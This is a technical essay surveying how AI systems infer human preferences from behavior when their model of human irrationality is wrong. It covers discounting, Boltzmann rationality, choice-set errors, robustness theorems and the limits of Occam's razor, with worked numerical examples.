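Hyperbolic discounting divides the value of an outcome d days away by 1 + kd, where k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so the person would rather have $100 today. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these count as $3.44 and $3.23. When day 30 arrives, they switch to preferring the $100. Someone who discounts by the same percentage for every day of delay never reverses a preference like this.

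Suppose that in the formula for Alice, k = 1, R = 2.5, and the reward arrives the day after she works. If we ignore the tiny penalty for lateness, working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, while working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33. She therefore waits, intending to work tomorrow. The same thing happens every day until the ninth, when she can no longer wait. Working is then worth 0.25 and not working is worth 0, so she does the task. She cares about the task throughout, since without discounting it would be worth 1.5 to her.

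*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) calls a person like this naive, because they wrongly expect to stick to their plan. A sophisticated discounter foresees the temptation to abandon it. In the paper's example, someone wants to eat at a vegetarian cafe, but the shortest route passes a donut shop. A naive discounter takes the shortest route and ends up eating donuts, while a sophisticated one takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

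Their program infers a person's preferences, beliefs and discounting together. In one test, the person ate at the donut chain twice and at the cafe once, after taking the longer route. A model without time inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts and has to treat the cafe trip as noise, which also makes its forecasts of later choices vague. The full model gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the cafe, and 54% of fifty human judges inferred the same preference.

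This is weak support because the judges' figure had a margin of error of seven percentage points, which makes it consistent with an even split. The person was also fictional, so the judges' opinion was the only available standard. When other judges explained the walks in their own words, they mentioned temptation less often than plain preferences or false beliefs, such as not knowing that a closer donut shop was open.

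In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, Peysakhovich (2018) tested whether a large amount of data could make up for assuming that people are rational. The simulated person is on a diet and has two reward functions. The impulsive one, system 1, assigns 1 to a donut and 0 to a kale smoothie. The deliberate one, system 2, assigns −1 to the donut and 1 to the smoothie. Resisting the donut takes self-control, which subtracts ψ times the reward that system 1 forgoes. If both snacks are in front of the dieter, the smoothie is worth 1 − ψ and the donut −1, so the dieter takes the smoothie only if ψ is 2 or less. System 1 also discounts the future more steeply than system 2, so when choosing a snack for tomorrow, the dieter can pick the smoothie even if ψ is above 2.

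Peysakhovich set ψ to 5 and placed the dieter on a grid with one donut and one smoothie. The dieter walked around the donut to reach the smoothie when starting from the corner of the grid, but ate the donut when starting close to it. A learner that assumed a single reward function concluded that the dieter liked donuts, even though it had many of these walks to learn from and knew the true discount rates. Its model had no other way to explain why the dieter ate the donut when starting near it. A system that acted on this conclusion would offer the dieter a donut rather than nothing.

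Here too, the learner gets more data under a wrong link, but this time the error remains at the end. Learners with the correct two-system model inferred that only system 1 liked donuts. But a partly correct model was not always enough. One learner included both systems but wrongly assumed that system 1 ignores the dieter's future self-control, and it made the same mistake as the rational learner. Calling this a mistake depends on a value judgment, because Peysakhovich stipulates that system 2's reward function is the dieter's true one.

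### Ninety-nine boring days

Steinhardt and Evans give another example, in which someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions correctly. A model that correctly represents the goal predicts 100%. But if the second model is slightly wrong about how the work leads to the goal, and so predicts two days off that the person doesn't take, its accuracy falls to 98%. An engineer who selects models by accuracy would then choose the first model, even though it is wrong about the person's values.

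The outcome depends partly on how the engineer measures accuracy. Counting correct guesses treats day 100 like any other day. The log score, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to what happened, heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. It can therefore favor a model of the goal that is somewhat less certain each day, but not one that is much less certain. If the "enjoys boring tasks" model gives the boring task a 99% probability every day, it gives the whole record a probability of 0.99⁹⁹ · 0.01, or about 0.0037. A model of the goal that gives the right action 95% every day has a better log score, because it gives the record a probability of about 0.0059. At 94% a day, that probability falls to about 0.0021, and the model of the goal loses.

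Steinhardt and Evans raise an objection to their own example. Real behavior is much richer than a choice between working and not working. Someone studying for an exam reads particular chapters in a particular order and practices the questions they got wrong. A model that includes the exam could predict these details, while a model in which the person simply likes studying could not. With enough detail, the true explanation should also be the best predictor.

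Steinhardt and Evans call this objection reasonable, but reply that researchers have had similar expectations before and been wrong. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, with phrases nested inside other phrases. Yet language models with this structure built in predicted the next word less well than models that treated text as a simple sequence. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that the tree structure improves predictions only in uncommon cases, such as long or nested dependencies, so modeling it correctly adds little to the average score. Inferring people's plans might likewise improve predictions too rarely to raise the average score much.

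The reply shows that the objection can fail, but not that it usually will. It also predates today's large language models, which have no built-in parse trees but handle nested sentences well. Their success suggests that a flexible predictor with enough data can pick up structure that matters only occasionally. But the part of such a predictor that represents what the person wants is not labeled.

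Records of real behavior may also leave out the day that matters. Steinhardt and Evans note that most services have short snapshots of many people rather than long histories of a few. Even long histories, they add, mainly cover what people do online. A company may have a complete record of a student reading course notes but no record of the student passing the exam and getting an internship. If day 100 is missing, the "enjoys boring tasks" model predicts the data perfectly.

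The mistake would show up if circumstances changed. If the person were offered a shortcut to the goal on day 50, they would take it, but the model would predict another fifty days of boring work. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward function and focusing on getting those right. This would not help with every mistake. In another of their examples, a smoker named Bob would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, and a model in which he values smoking keeps predicting his behavior well in new circumstances.

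The 99-day example shows how a model that predicts behavior more accurately can be worse at inferring preferences. But it is a thought experiment, and nobody has measured how often real model selection goes wrong in this way.

### Options that people never considered

To interpret a choice, a learner also has to know which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The store has an expensive pack in flashy packaging and a cheaper pack that contains more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

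The error comes from the sum in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which runs over the available options (the choice set). If the shopper saw only the expensive pack, the probability of choosing it was 1 whatever they value, so the purchase is no evidence of their preferences. Suppose the robot instead assumes that the shopper saw two packs whose values differ by 1, sets β = 1, and starts out undecided about which pack the shopper prefers. After one purchase it assigns a 73% probability to the shopper preferring the expensive pack, and after three identical purchases 95%, even though none of the purchases is evidence for that preference.

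Freedman and colleagues tested different errors in the choice set with simulated people, who demonstrated routes across a grid containing lava. They drew the real and assumed choice sets at random, 24 times for each type of error. They measured regret, the true reward that the robot lost by assuming the wrong choice set instead of the right one. In the table, the "best option" is the one the person actually values most across both sets.

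| Could the person choose the best option? | Error in the assumed choice set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Options missing | 0.04 |
| Yes | Extra options | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Extra options | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every type of error, so in a typical run the robot acted just as well as it would have with the right set. The first two rows are exact opposites, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. If the person would make the same choice from either set, swapping the real and assumed sets turns the robot's loss into an equal gain. The average regret is therefore zero when both arrangements are equally likely. An individual error can still be harmful, because the losses and gains cancel only on average.

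The last row contains the worst failures. Suppose that a person has only two routes available, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's assumed set includes that route but not the one the person rejected, and all its other routes are shorter and cross less lava. The person therefore appears to have picked the worst route available, and the robot infers that they want to walk as far as possible through as much lava as possible, which is the opposite of what they want. Such failures were rare but large. The mean regret was 2.06, and a single run with a regret of 24.7 accounted for about half of the total.

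Freedman and colleagues conclude that designers should probably err toward assuming too many options. If the person has at least two real options, a set that includes all of them also includes something worse than the person's choice, which prevents a complete reversal. This does not protect the peanut shopper, who noticed only one pack. The average benefit of extra options in the second row is also too small to distinguish from chance with 24 runs.

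*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the opposite advice. In its example, an inexperienced person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee, and spills 75% of the coffee even on their best attempt. A robot that assumes the person could have made any movement concludes that they wanted to spill it. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, with a perfectly rational teacher, assuming too many options can make the robot certain of the wrong reward function, while assuming too few can at worst leave its beliefs unchanged.

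The two recommendations suit different situations. On average, extra options did harm only when the person could not choose the best option. The coffee example is such a case, as is any task too hard for the person demonstrating it.

Jonnavittula and Losey also tested their advice on ten students, who taught a robot arm three tasks that the controls prevented them from demonstrating properly. One learner assumed that the students could have made any movement. A second learner compared each demonstration only with similar or simpler movements, such as ones with fewer or steadier joystick inputs. The second learner estimated the intended reward function more accurately, and the robot then performed the tasks better. The learners differed mainly in the options they assumed the students had, so the study is good evidence that the link caused the failure, though the sample was small.

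### When irrationality helps

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan show that an irrational person can be easier to learn from than a rational one if the learner knows how the person is irrational. They started with the standard equation for planning, in which a person picks the action with the highest total of immediate reward and discounted future value. They then altered one part of the equation at a time to simulate a bias. For example, changing the probabilities of outcomes produces an optimist, and shortening the planning horizon produces a short-sighted person.

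They first tested these people in twenty small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. Every bias except a form of loss aversion had at least one strength at which a learner that modeled the person correctly inferred rewards better than it could from a perfectly rational person.

Rational people with different values often do the same thing. Suppose one action is worth θ, which is positive, and the alternative is worth 0. A rational person always takes the first action, so a learner can't tell from their behavior how large θ is. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ = 1 and 88% of the time if θ = 2. With enough observations, a learner that knows β can work out θ from how often the person chooses the worse action. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reports a related result for choices between two options under uncertainty.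 The more uncertain the decision problem, the easier it is to identify how a person trades off different kinds of mistakes.

A driving simulation showed the same pattern. The driver had to merge into a lane with two slower cars, and the learner had to work out which of four possible weights the driver placed on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the cars whatever the weight, so the learner gained only 0.004 units of information from them, out of a possible 1.39. It gained 0.70 units from drivers who planned three steps ahead, because they merged if they cared little about speed but went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot.

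These benefits depend on having the right model. When the learner treated people with other biases as Boltzmann-rational, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behavior and kept its starting beliefs. The loss from using the wrong model was much larger than any difference between biases that were modeled correctly. For example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. A learner using the Boltzmann model would infer that the larger reward is worth little more than the small one, or even less.

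Two other projects build specific human limits into the model. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) uses a person's decisions to estimate the shape of their discounting. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) jointly infers people's goals and how much computation they put into a decision.

In Chan, Critch and Dragan's simulations, the correct model of the simulated people is also the best possible predictor of their behavior. The results therefore support improving human models, and include no case in which a better predictor infers preferences less accurately. They do not show how well a learner would infer the preferences of real people, whose biases are mixed and partly unknown.

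People's behavior also changes as they learn a task. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated people who were still learning what their actions led to. In their simplest example, a person chooses between two actions, each of which produces an apple or a banana entirely at random. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either action, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. A beginner who gets an apple and tries the same action again reveals that they like apples.

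On a grid with 25 possible reward functions, a learner that treated these beginners as experts gave the true one a probability only slightly above the initial 4%, even after 181 demonstrations. Modeling them as beginners was enough for good inference in most cases, even when the assumptions about exactly how they learned were wrong. The expert model did worst on the earliest demonstrations, which supports the common approach of letting people practice a task before recording them.

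## How much a small error in the human model can matter

Dragan's optimism is based on a theorem she proved with Hong and Bhatia. Under one assumption about behavior, a small error in the human model can cause only a small error in the inferred reward function. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) explain why this matters. No human model will ever be completely right. Engineers can manage a model's faults if a mostly accurate model gives mostly accurate rewards, but the problem may be "practically insurmountable" if a slight error in the model can produce a large error in the rewards. Skalse and Abate's own theorems give much less reason for optimism than the one Dragan proved with Hong and Bhatia.

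### A tiny quirk that reverses the conclusion

Hong and Bhatia represent a person's values with a parameter θ in the reward function. The learner picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable under the human model. The model error is the KL divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the model's. The reward error is the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one.

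In tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a wheel, even a very small error in the human model can lead to a large reward error. This is true for any human model, any set of recorded actions and any limit on the model error, however tight. There is always a possible person whose behavior stays within that limit, but for whom the reward error is more than half the largest possible value. The recorded actions are even the ones this person is most likely to take.

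In one example, a person makes a single decision with actions from 0 to 1. The reward for action a is a^θ · (1 − a)^(1−θ), so people with θ near 0 like low actions and people with θ near 1 like high ones. The learner uses the Boltzmann model and has seen one action, very close to 1, so it infers that θ is near 1. But the person actually likes low actions. The model is wrong about people with θ below 0.001, who choose actions in a tiny interval around the observed one about a billion times as often as it predicts.

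If the interval is a trillionth wide, a person with θ near 0 lands in it about once in 1,700 choices, and the model error, measured by KL divergence, is about 0.01. The recorded action is "most likely" only in the sense that no other point has a higher probability density. The person almost never takes it, and a few dozen ordinary choices would usually move the learner's estimate back toward the true θ.

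The theorem also covers large datasets, but only with a person who has a separate quirk at every action that happens to be in the data. Hong and Bhatia consider this unlikely in practice, which seems right. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every conceivable person, but it is not evidence that real people cause such errors.

### The hopeful theorem

Their main result excludes people like this by assumption, and then gives a limit:

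expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) · KL divergence

The KL divergence here compares the person's behavior with the model's predictions for the person's true θ, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Halving this divergence halves the upper bound on the reward error.

The constant c comes from the assumption, which is called strong log-concavity. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve must bend downward everywhere, with a curvature of at least c:

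log P(a; θ′) ≤ log P(a; θ) + slope · (θ′ − θ) − (c/2) · (θ′ − θ)²

A curve like this has only one peak, so once an action starts to become less likely as θ rises, it can't become more likely again. Hong and Bhatia give the example of someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Making chocolate more rewarding will never cause them to prefer vanilla.

They also found a simple case where the rule fails. In a small grid, moving up from the center is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Moving up is the best choice only when θ is below 4 or above 6. A learner that sees someone move up therefore has two separate explanations, and a small error in its model of the person can make it switch from one to the other. The person in this example isn't behaving strangely, and the same thing can happen whenever one action serves two different goals.

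A short argument shows where the limit comes from. Let D(θ) be the KL divergence between the person's behavior and the model's predictions for θ. With plenty of data, the learner picks the value θ̃ that makes D smallest. Log-concavity forces D to rise at least quadratically on either side of that minimum, so at the true value θ*,

D(θ*) ≥ D(θ̃) + (c/2) · (θ̃ − θ*)²

D(θ̃) can't be negative, so rearranging gives the theorem. (Hong and Bhatia's published proof takes a longer route. One of its steps treats the recorded actions as if they came from a person with the inferred θ, which is not the case. The shorter argument doesn't need that step.)

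The theorem requires D(θ*) to be small, but engineers can rarely observe D(θ*). They observe D(θ̃), the fit at the values the learner chose as best, which can be excellent even when the model is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes this point about the maximum-entropy model, in which people trade off reward against keeping their choices random. That model can fit any behavior in which every action has some chance of occurring, but if the person doesn't follow the model, the reward function that fits may not be the person's own.

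### Tests with simulated and human pilots

Hong and Bhatia tested whether small errors in the human model come with small errors in the inferred reward in practice. In their grid tasks, a simulated person can head for a goal worth 3, passing lava that ends the attempt with nothing, or settle for a waypoint worth 1 that is closer and often safer. Moves go in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The learner knows everything except the value of the goal. Some of the simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping, so they headed for the goal too readily. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. The learner assumed that people had neither bias. In all three grids, both the model error and the reward error were larger when the bias was stronger, but the reward error grew less than proportionally with the model error.

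The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which a pilot steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated pilots misjudged the strength of their engines, and others had not finished learning to fly.

Ten people then played a version with simpler controls. They tended not to allow for gravity, and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. Hong and Bhatia trained a network to imitate their pooled play and treated this clone as the true human. The learner's model followed the clone with probability α and a near-optimal pilot otherwise. As α rose, both the model error and the reward error fell.

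This is good evidence that modeling people's real mistakes can help, but the design made success likely. At α = 1 the model is identical to the source of the behavior, so each step of the blend brings it closer to how people behave given where the pad is. An engineer could do the same only with recordings of people whose goals are known. Milli and Dragan's blend did not help their robot, but neither of the models it combined was a copy of the people it was meant to describe.

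### Why a better model can still infer worse

Hong and Bhatia write that, if their assumption holds, refining the human model "will monotonically improve the accuracy of the learned reward". The theorem doesn't imply this, because it only bounds the reward error from above, and the error can rise while the bound falls.

We can extend the ice cream example to show this. A customer values chocolate over vanilla by θ = 1, and the learner knows only that θ is between 0 and 2. The customer follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, so they pick chocolate 73% of the time. They also take a cone instead of a cup 90% of the time, whatever the flavor. Model A has the right formula for flavors but predicts cones only half the time. Model B predicts cones correctly but wrongly adds a boost of 0.5 to chocolate because of its place on the counter.

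| | KL divergence | Inferred θ | Squared reward error | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.37 | 1 | 0 | 10.5 |
| Model B | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

Both models are strongly log-concave, with c = 0.07. Replacing model A with model B removes more than 90% of the model error and correspondingly lowers the upper bound on the reward error, but the actual reward error rises from zero.

The theorem guarantees only that the reward error goes to zero if the model error does. It is therefore compatible with Milli and Dragan's nine-record example, in which the model that predicts behavior better gives a worse estimate of the reward.

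The inequality behind the theorem also shows which improvements to look for. Before we drop D(θ̃), it limits the squared reward error to (2/c) · (D(θ*) − D(θ̃)). The difference is the part of the model error that a wrong θ can remove. Model A is equally wrong about cones for every θ, so the difference is zero. It isn't zero for Model B, because setting θ to 0.5 makes that model's predictions perfect.

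### People who rarely choose the worse option

The ceiling can also be too high to be useful. With two options and β = 1, the curvature at any point is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better option. This means 2/c is at least about 10 if p is 73%, and at least 200 if p is 99%.

Under the Boltzmann formula, a person who chooses an option 99% of the time values it 4.6 more than the alternative, and a person who chooses it 99.9% of the time values it 6.9 more. The KL divergence between these two behaviors is only 0.014, so a barely noticeable error in the model can increase the inferred strength of a preference by half.

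Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) found the same problem in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*. Their learner watches a simulated gambler who is still finding out which slot machine pays best, and infers what the gambler believes about each machine. The upper limit on the learner's error grows with the mismatch between how the gambler chooses and how the learner assumes they choose. The estimates become unstable once the gambler plays one machine almost exclusively, so Petriconi and colleagues use only the rounds in which the gambler is still exploring.

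### Which models tolerate which errors

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyzes the problem without assuming log-concavity. It considers a learner with unlimited data that finds a reward function whose predicted behavior exactly matches the person's. The learner's human model is wrong about how the person's real reward function produces that behavior. The model is robust to this error if the learner is guaranteed to find a reward function equivalent to the real one, whatever that is.

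The analysis uses two standards for whether two reward functions are equivalent. The weaker standard requires them to have the same optimal policies, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when a system can't find the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
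|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum-entropy | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

The middle row shows that the Boltzmann model is more robust than its reputation suggests. Someone who takes the best action 60% of the time and otherwise picks at random does not follow the Boltzmann formula, but a learner that assumes the formula will still find the right policy. The model fails when the row's condition is not met, as with Alice, who puts off her paper for eight days. She waits more often than she works, even though working is better.

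### Wrong discount rates and wrong beliefs about the world

None of the three models tolerates any error in the discount rate or in the dynamics (what actions lead to). *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee similar policies. Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that the policies would still be similar.

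The 2024 paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The calculation first removes differences that never affect how policies compare, then rescales both functions to the same size. A distance of 0 means they rank all policies the same way, 1 means the rankings are opposite, and 0.5 means they are roughly unrelated. Any error in the discount rate or the dynamics, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5.

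Skalse and Abate explain this with an example in which someone can take a direct route or go through an intermediate stop. Suppose the stop is a café on the way to work, the person enjoys it by 1, and nothing else matters to them. They value a reward one step away at 0.91 of its full value, but the learner assumes 0.9. A reward function could add 900 for reaching the café and subtract 1,000 for the walk from there to work. Under the assumed rate, these changes cancel (900 − 0.9 · 1,000 = 0), so the learner cannot rule out this reward function. Under the true rate, they total 900 − 0.91 · 1,000 = −10, which outweighs the enjoyment of 1 and makes the café look 9 worse than walking straight past. If the two rates were closer, the added numbers would have to be larger to have the same effect, but the theorem allows rewards of any size.

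Errors about dynamics work the same way. If the learner's model has people slipping on 10% of steps, the learner can add 900 to the reward for every slip and subtract 100 for every clean step without changing the average reward under that model. If people really slip on 11% of steps, these changes raise the average reward by 10 per step.

A system that also plans with the wrong rate of 0.9 will stop at the café, as the person does. Its two errors offset each other, so correcting the rate only in the planner makes its decisions worse. More generally, a learner that assumes the Boltzmann model and plans with the same wrong settings, in the place where it watched the person, will reproduce the person's most frequent choices. The danger comes from using the reward function under other conditions, but Hong and Bhatia point out that engineers infer rewards instead of copying behavior because conditions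 may change.

### Why the two sets of results differ

Hong and Bhatia also analyzed wrong discount rates, and their conclusion sounds like the opposite. They prove that

KL divergence ≤ 2 · (number of actions) · R_max · |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the person's rate and the assumed one, and R_max is the largest possible reward. Together with the main theorem, this makes the limit on the reward error shrink in proportion to the error in the rate.

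The main difference is which reward functions the learner may consider. In Hong and Bhatia's grids the only unknown is the value of the goal, so the learner cannot add 900 in one place and subtract 1,000 in another. If it could set a separate reward for every step, changes like these would leave its predictions unchanged. The curves in the log-concavity condition would then be flat in some directions, so no positive c would exist and the theorem would not apply. Skalse and Abate similarly object that Hong and Bhatia assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases.

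The two groups also measure error differently. If no reward can exceed 10, the café trick can change the value of a route by at most 0.01 · 10 = 0.1, which is a small error by Hong and Bhatia's measure. But if the café is worth only 0.05 to the person, a change of 0.1 is enough to reverse the choice. This matters under Skalse and Abate's measure, which depends only on how policies rank.

Skalse and Abate's measure is so strict that no continuous human model can guarantee anything against small changes in behavior. One person might prefer A by 0.01 and another prefer B by 0.01. With β = 1, they choose A 50.25% and 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point is enough to mistake one person for the other, even though their preferences are as far apart as the measure allows.

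If these people really are almost indifferent, the mistake does them almost no harm, and Hong and Bhatia's measure is more sensible. But someone who cares a great deal and chooses badly can also make nearly random choices. For that person, the direction of the preference is what matters, and a learner with a fixed β can't distinguish the two cases.

Skalse and Abate's results are also about the worst case, so a single contrived reward function is enough to rule out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the set of reward functions could remove such cases. For example, if only one step in the task carries any reward, a wrong discount rate does no harm. But if an engineer leaves the true reward function out of the limited set, that introduces another error.

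Hong and Bhatia's bound for discount rates is too loose to be very reassuring. With five actions, rewards of up to 4, and discount rates of 0.97 and 0.98, it limits the KL divergence to about 670. The divergence between someone who always takes the same action and a model that guesses evenly among five is only 1.6. Their tests are better evidence, since reward errors stayed small, though every test involved a single unknown number.

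### People who act on a slightly wrong goal

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents a more recent result that falls between these positions. The learner watches the same person in several environments with different dynamics. This rules out many of the contrived reward functions, because terms added to the reward that cancel out in one environment may not cancel out in another. The paper also measures how much reward a system loses by acting on what it learned.

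It assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of known features. The person can depart from the human model only by acting as it predicts for a reward function close to their real one, and that function must be the same in every environment. The system's loss then has two parts. One comes from limited data and shrinks with more demonstrations. The other is proportional to what the person loses by acting on the slightly wrong function, and no number of demonstrations removes it.

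If the learner is wrong only about how random the person is, the limit on this lasting part grows with the square of the mismatch, so the limit for a 10% mismatch is a quarter of the limit for a 20% mismatch. This kind of mismatch counts as a loss only because the paper's measure of reward includes a bonus for randomness.

These conditions cover someone who is a little mistaken about the task or whose choices are a little noisier than expected, but not Peysakhovich's dieter, who values the smoothie but eats the donut when it is nearby, because no reward function near the dieter's real one predicts that choice.

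## When perfect prediction still leaves values undetermined

Engineers can usually check a model of human behavior only by how well it predicts what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a model that predicts every choice a person would make in every situation is not enough to work out what that person wants.

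### Planners and rewards

One model of a person has two parts, a reward function R, which represents the person's values, and a planner p. For any reward function, the planner gives what this person would do in each situation if they had that reward function. It contains all of the person's rationality, habits and biases. A planner–reward pair fits the person if p(R) is exactly what they do.

The late-night viewer provides an example with two actions. To keep it simple, suppose that they now watch another video every night, instead of on 73% of nights. Three different pairs predict this perfectly:

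| Planner | Reward for video | Reward for sleep | Predicted choice | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational (picks the higher reward) | 1 | 0 | Video | Queue a video |
| Anti-rational (picks the lower reward) | −1 | 0 | Video | End the session |
| Indifferent (always picks the video) | 0 | 0 | Video | Anything |

The anti-rational planner with −R makes the same prediction as the rational planner with R because the two reversals cancel. The indifferent planner ignores rewards, so it fits any reward function, including one that assigns sleep a hundred times the reward of the video. This alone proves Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function.

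Watching the viewer in other situations would not help determine their values. A learner that knows someone is rational can narrow down that person's rewards by observing them in enough different environments. But if the planner is unknown, reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the predictions unchanged in every environment.

If a system has to act anyway, then whatever it does, its average loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss. For example, if the viewer values either the video or sleep more by 1, always queuing a video risks losing 1 a night, and so does always ending the session. Tossing a coin makes the average loss 0.5 in either case. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result for choosing the right action. If two possible worlds produce the same records but the right action differs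 between them, any procedure that uses only the records is wrong at least half the time in one of them, however many records there are.

### Why simpler explanations are not enough

A person who always pursues the opposite of what they want is an absurd explanation. Scientists often reject absurd explanations by applying Occam's razor, the preference for simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner–reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then argue as follows:

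1. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the person's behavior. A program for any pair that fits is therefore almost a program for the behavior, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behavior itself.
2. A few extra instructions turn a program for the behavior into an empty explanation. One such explanation is the indifferent planner with zero reward. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. These are nearly as simple as any explanation can be.
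3. A few instructions also reverse the signs of a planner and a reward function, so the sensible pair and its opposite are about equally complex.

For example, suppose that the shortest program for someone's behavior is a million bits long, and that each of these conversions takes 100 bits. Every pair that fits the behavior is then at least 999,900 bits long, and the empty explanations are at most 1,000,100 bits long.

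These steps show only that the explanations are nearly equally simple. A standard simplicity rule halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit in its description, so even a 20-bit advantage would be decisive. If the sensible pair were the shortest way to describe the person's behavior, Occam's razor could still select it.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is longer. They argue that it must include how far each choice departs from what the person wants. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so picking one pair takes information that isn't in the behavior.

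This argument may be too broad, because it could also apply to physics. The laws of physics and the initial state of the universe together contain more information than the events that happen, since they also determine what would have happened if things had been different. Physicists still rely on simplicity to find them. However, the physical world seems to follow simple laws, while a brain may not contain a separate planner and reward function to find.

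The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is written as the single symbol "0" and every other pair is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that operations like reversing a sign take only a short program. They allow any planner and assume that the learner knows the environment and the person's behavior completely. Penalizing slow programs as well as long ones doesn't help, because the indifferent planner runs about as fast as any program that produces the behavior.

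Two opposite goals can fit the same choice even without an absurd planner. In the paper's poker example, a player has a full house, and only one unlikely hand could beat it. Her opponent bets as if he has that hand, and she calls. She may want the money and think, based on the odds, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her choice is rational either way. Watching her in other games might show which goal she has, but only with assumptions about how she plans. Examining the procedure she follows could also show this, since only one of the two procedures calculates odds from the cards. For a human player, that would require knowing what the signals in her brain mean.

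### Which behavior is a mistake?

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Christiano considers a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The learner only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants, but Christiano calls even this problem "wide open".

A system with such a table could do whatever the person would do. That is enough to match an expert, but a perfect imitation of the late-night viewer would also stay up watching videos. Christiano calls the model of human error "the main affair" because a system can do better than the person only if it knows which of their choices to copy and which to treat as mistakes.

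Training a model to predict a viewer's choices more accurately does not reveal whether the viewer loves the videos or cannot stop watching, since the choices look the same in both cases. Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar problem with a pilot who is attacked and hits back by reflex. A learner has to decide whether the reflex is evidence of the pilot's values, but it never observes the mental processes that would settle this.

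The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we treat people as having beliefs and goals because this helps us predict them. According to the blog post *preferences as an instinctive stance*, a preference learner needs to attribute preferences for a different reason, which is to find out what to satisfy.

Christiano accepts that simple models of error work in narrow domains where people are roughly rational, such as driving from one place to another. They probably wouldn't be enough for designing a city or running a company. There may not even be a good answer, because human decisions come from many interacting processes. Christiano suggests that if the brain as a whole optimizes anything, it is most likely reproductive success, which is not the answer we are looking for.

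### Learning biases from data

Engineers who cannot write down people's biases could try to learn them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to act as the planner. They began by assuming that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This was not enough, because someone who always minimizes −R also plans consistently. They therefore tried two further assumptions, one at a time:

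- The person is close to rational. The network first learned to imitate a simulated rational planner, and then adjusted its planner and rewards together to fit the person's behavior.
- The learner knows the person's rewards in some tasks. The network learned the planner from 7,000 such tasks and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others.

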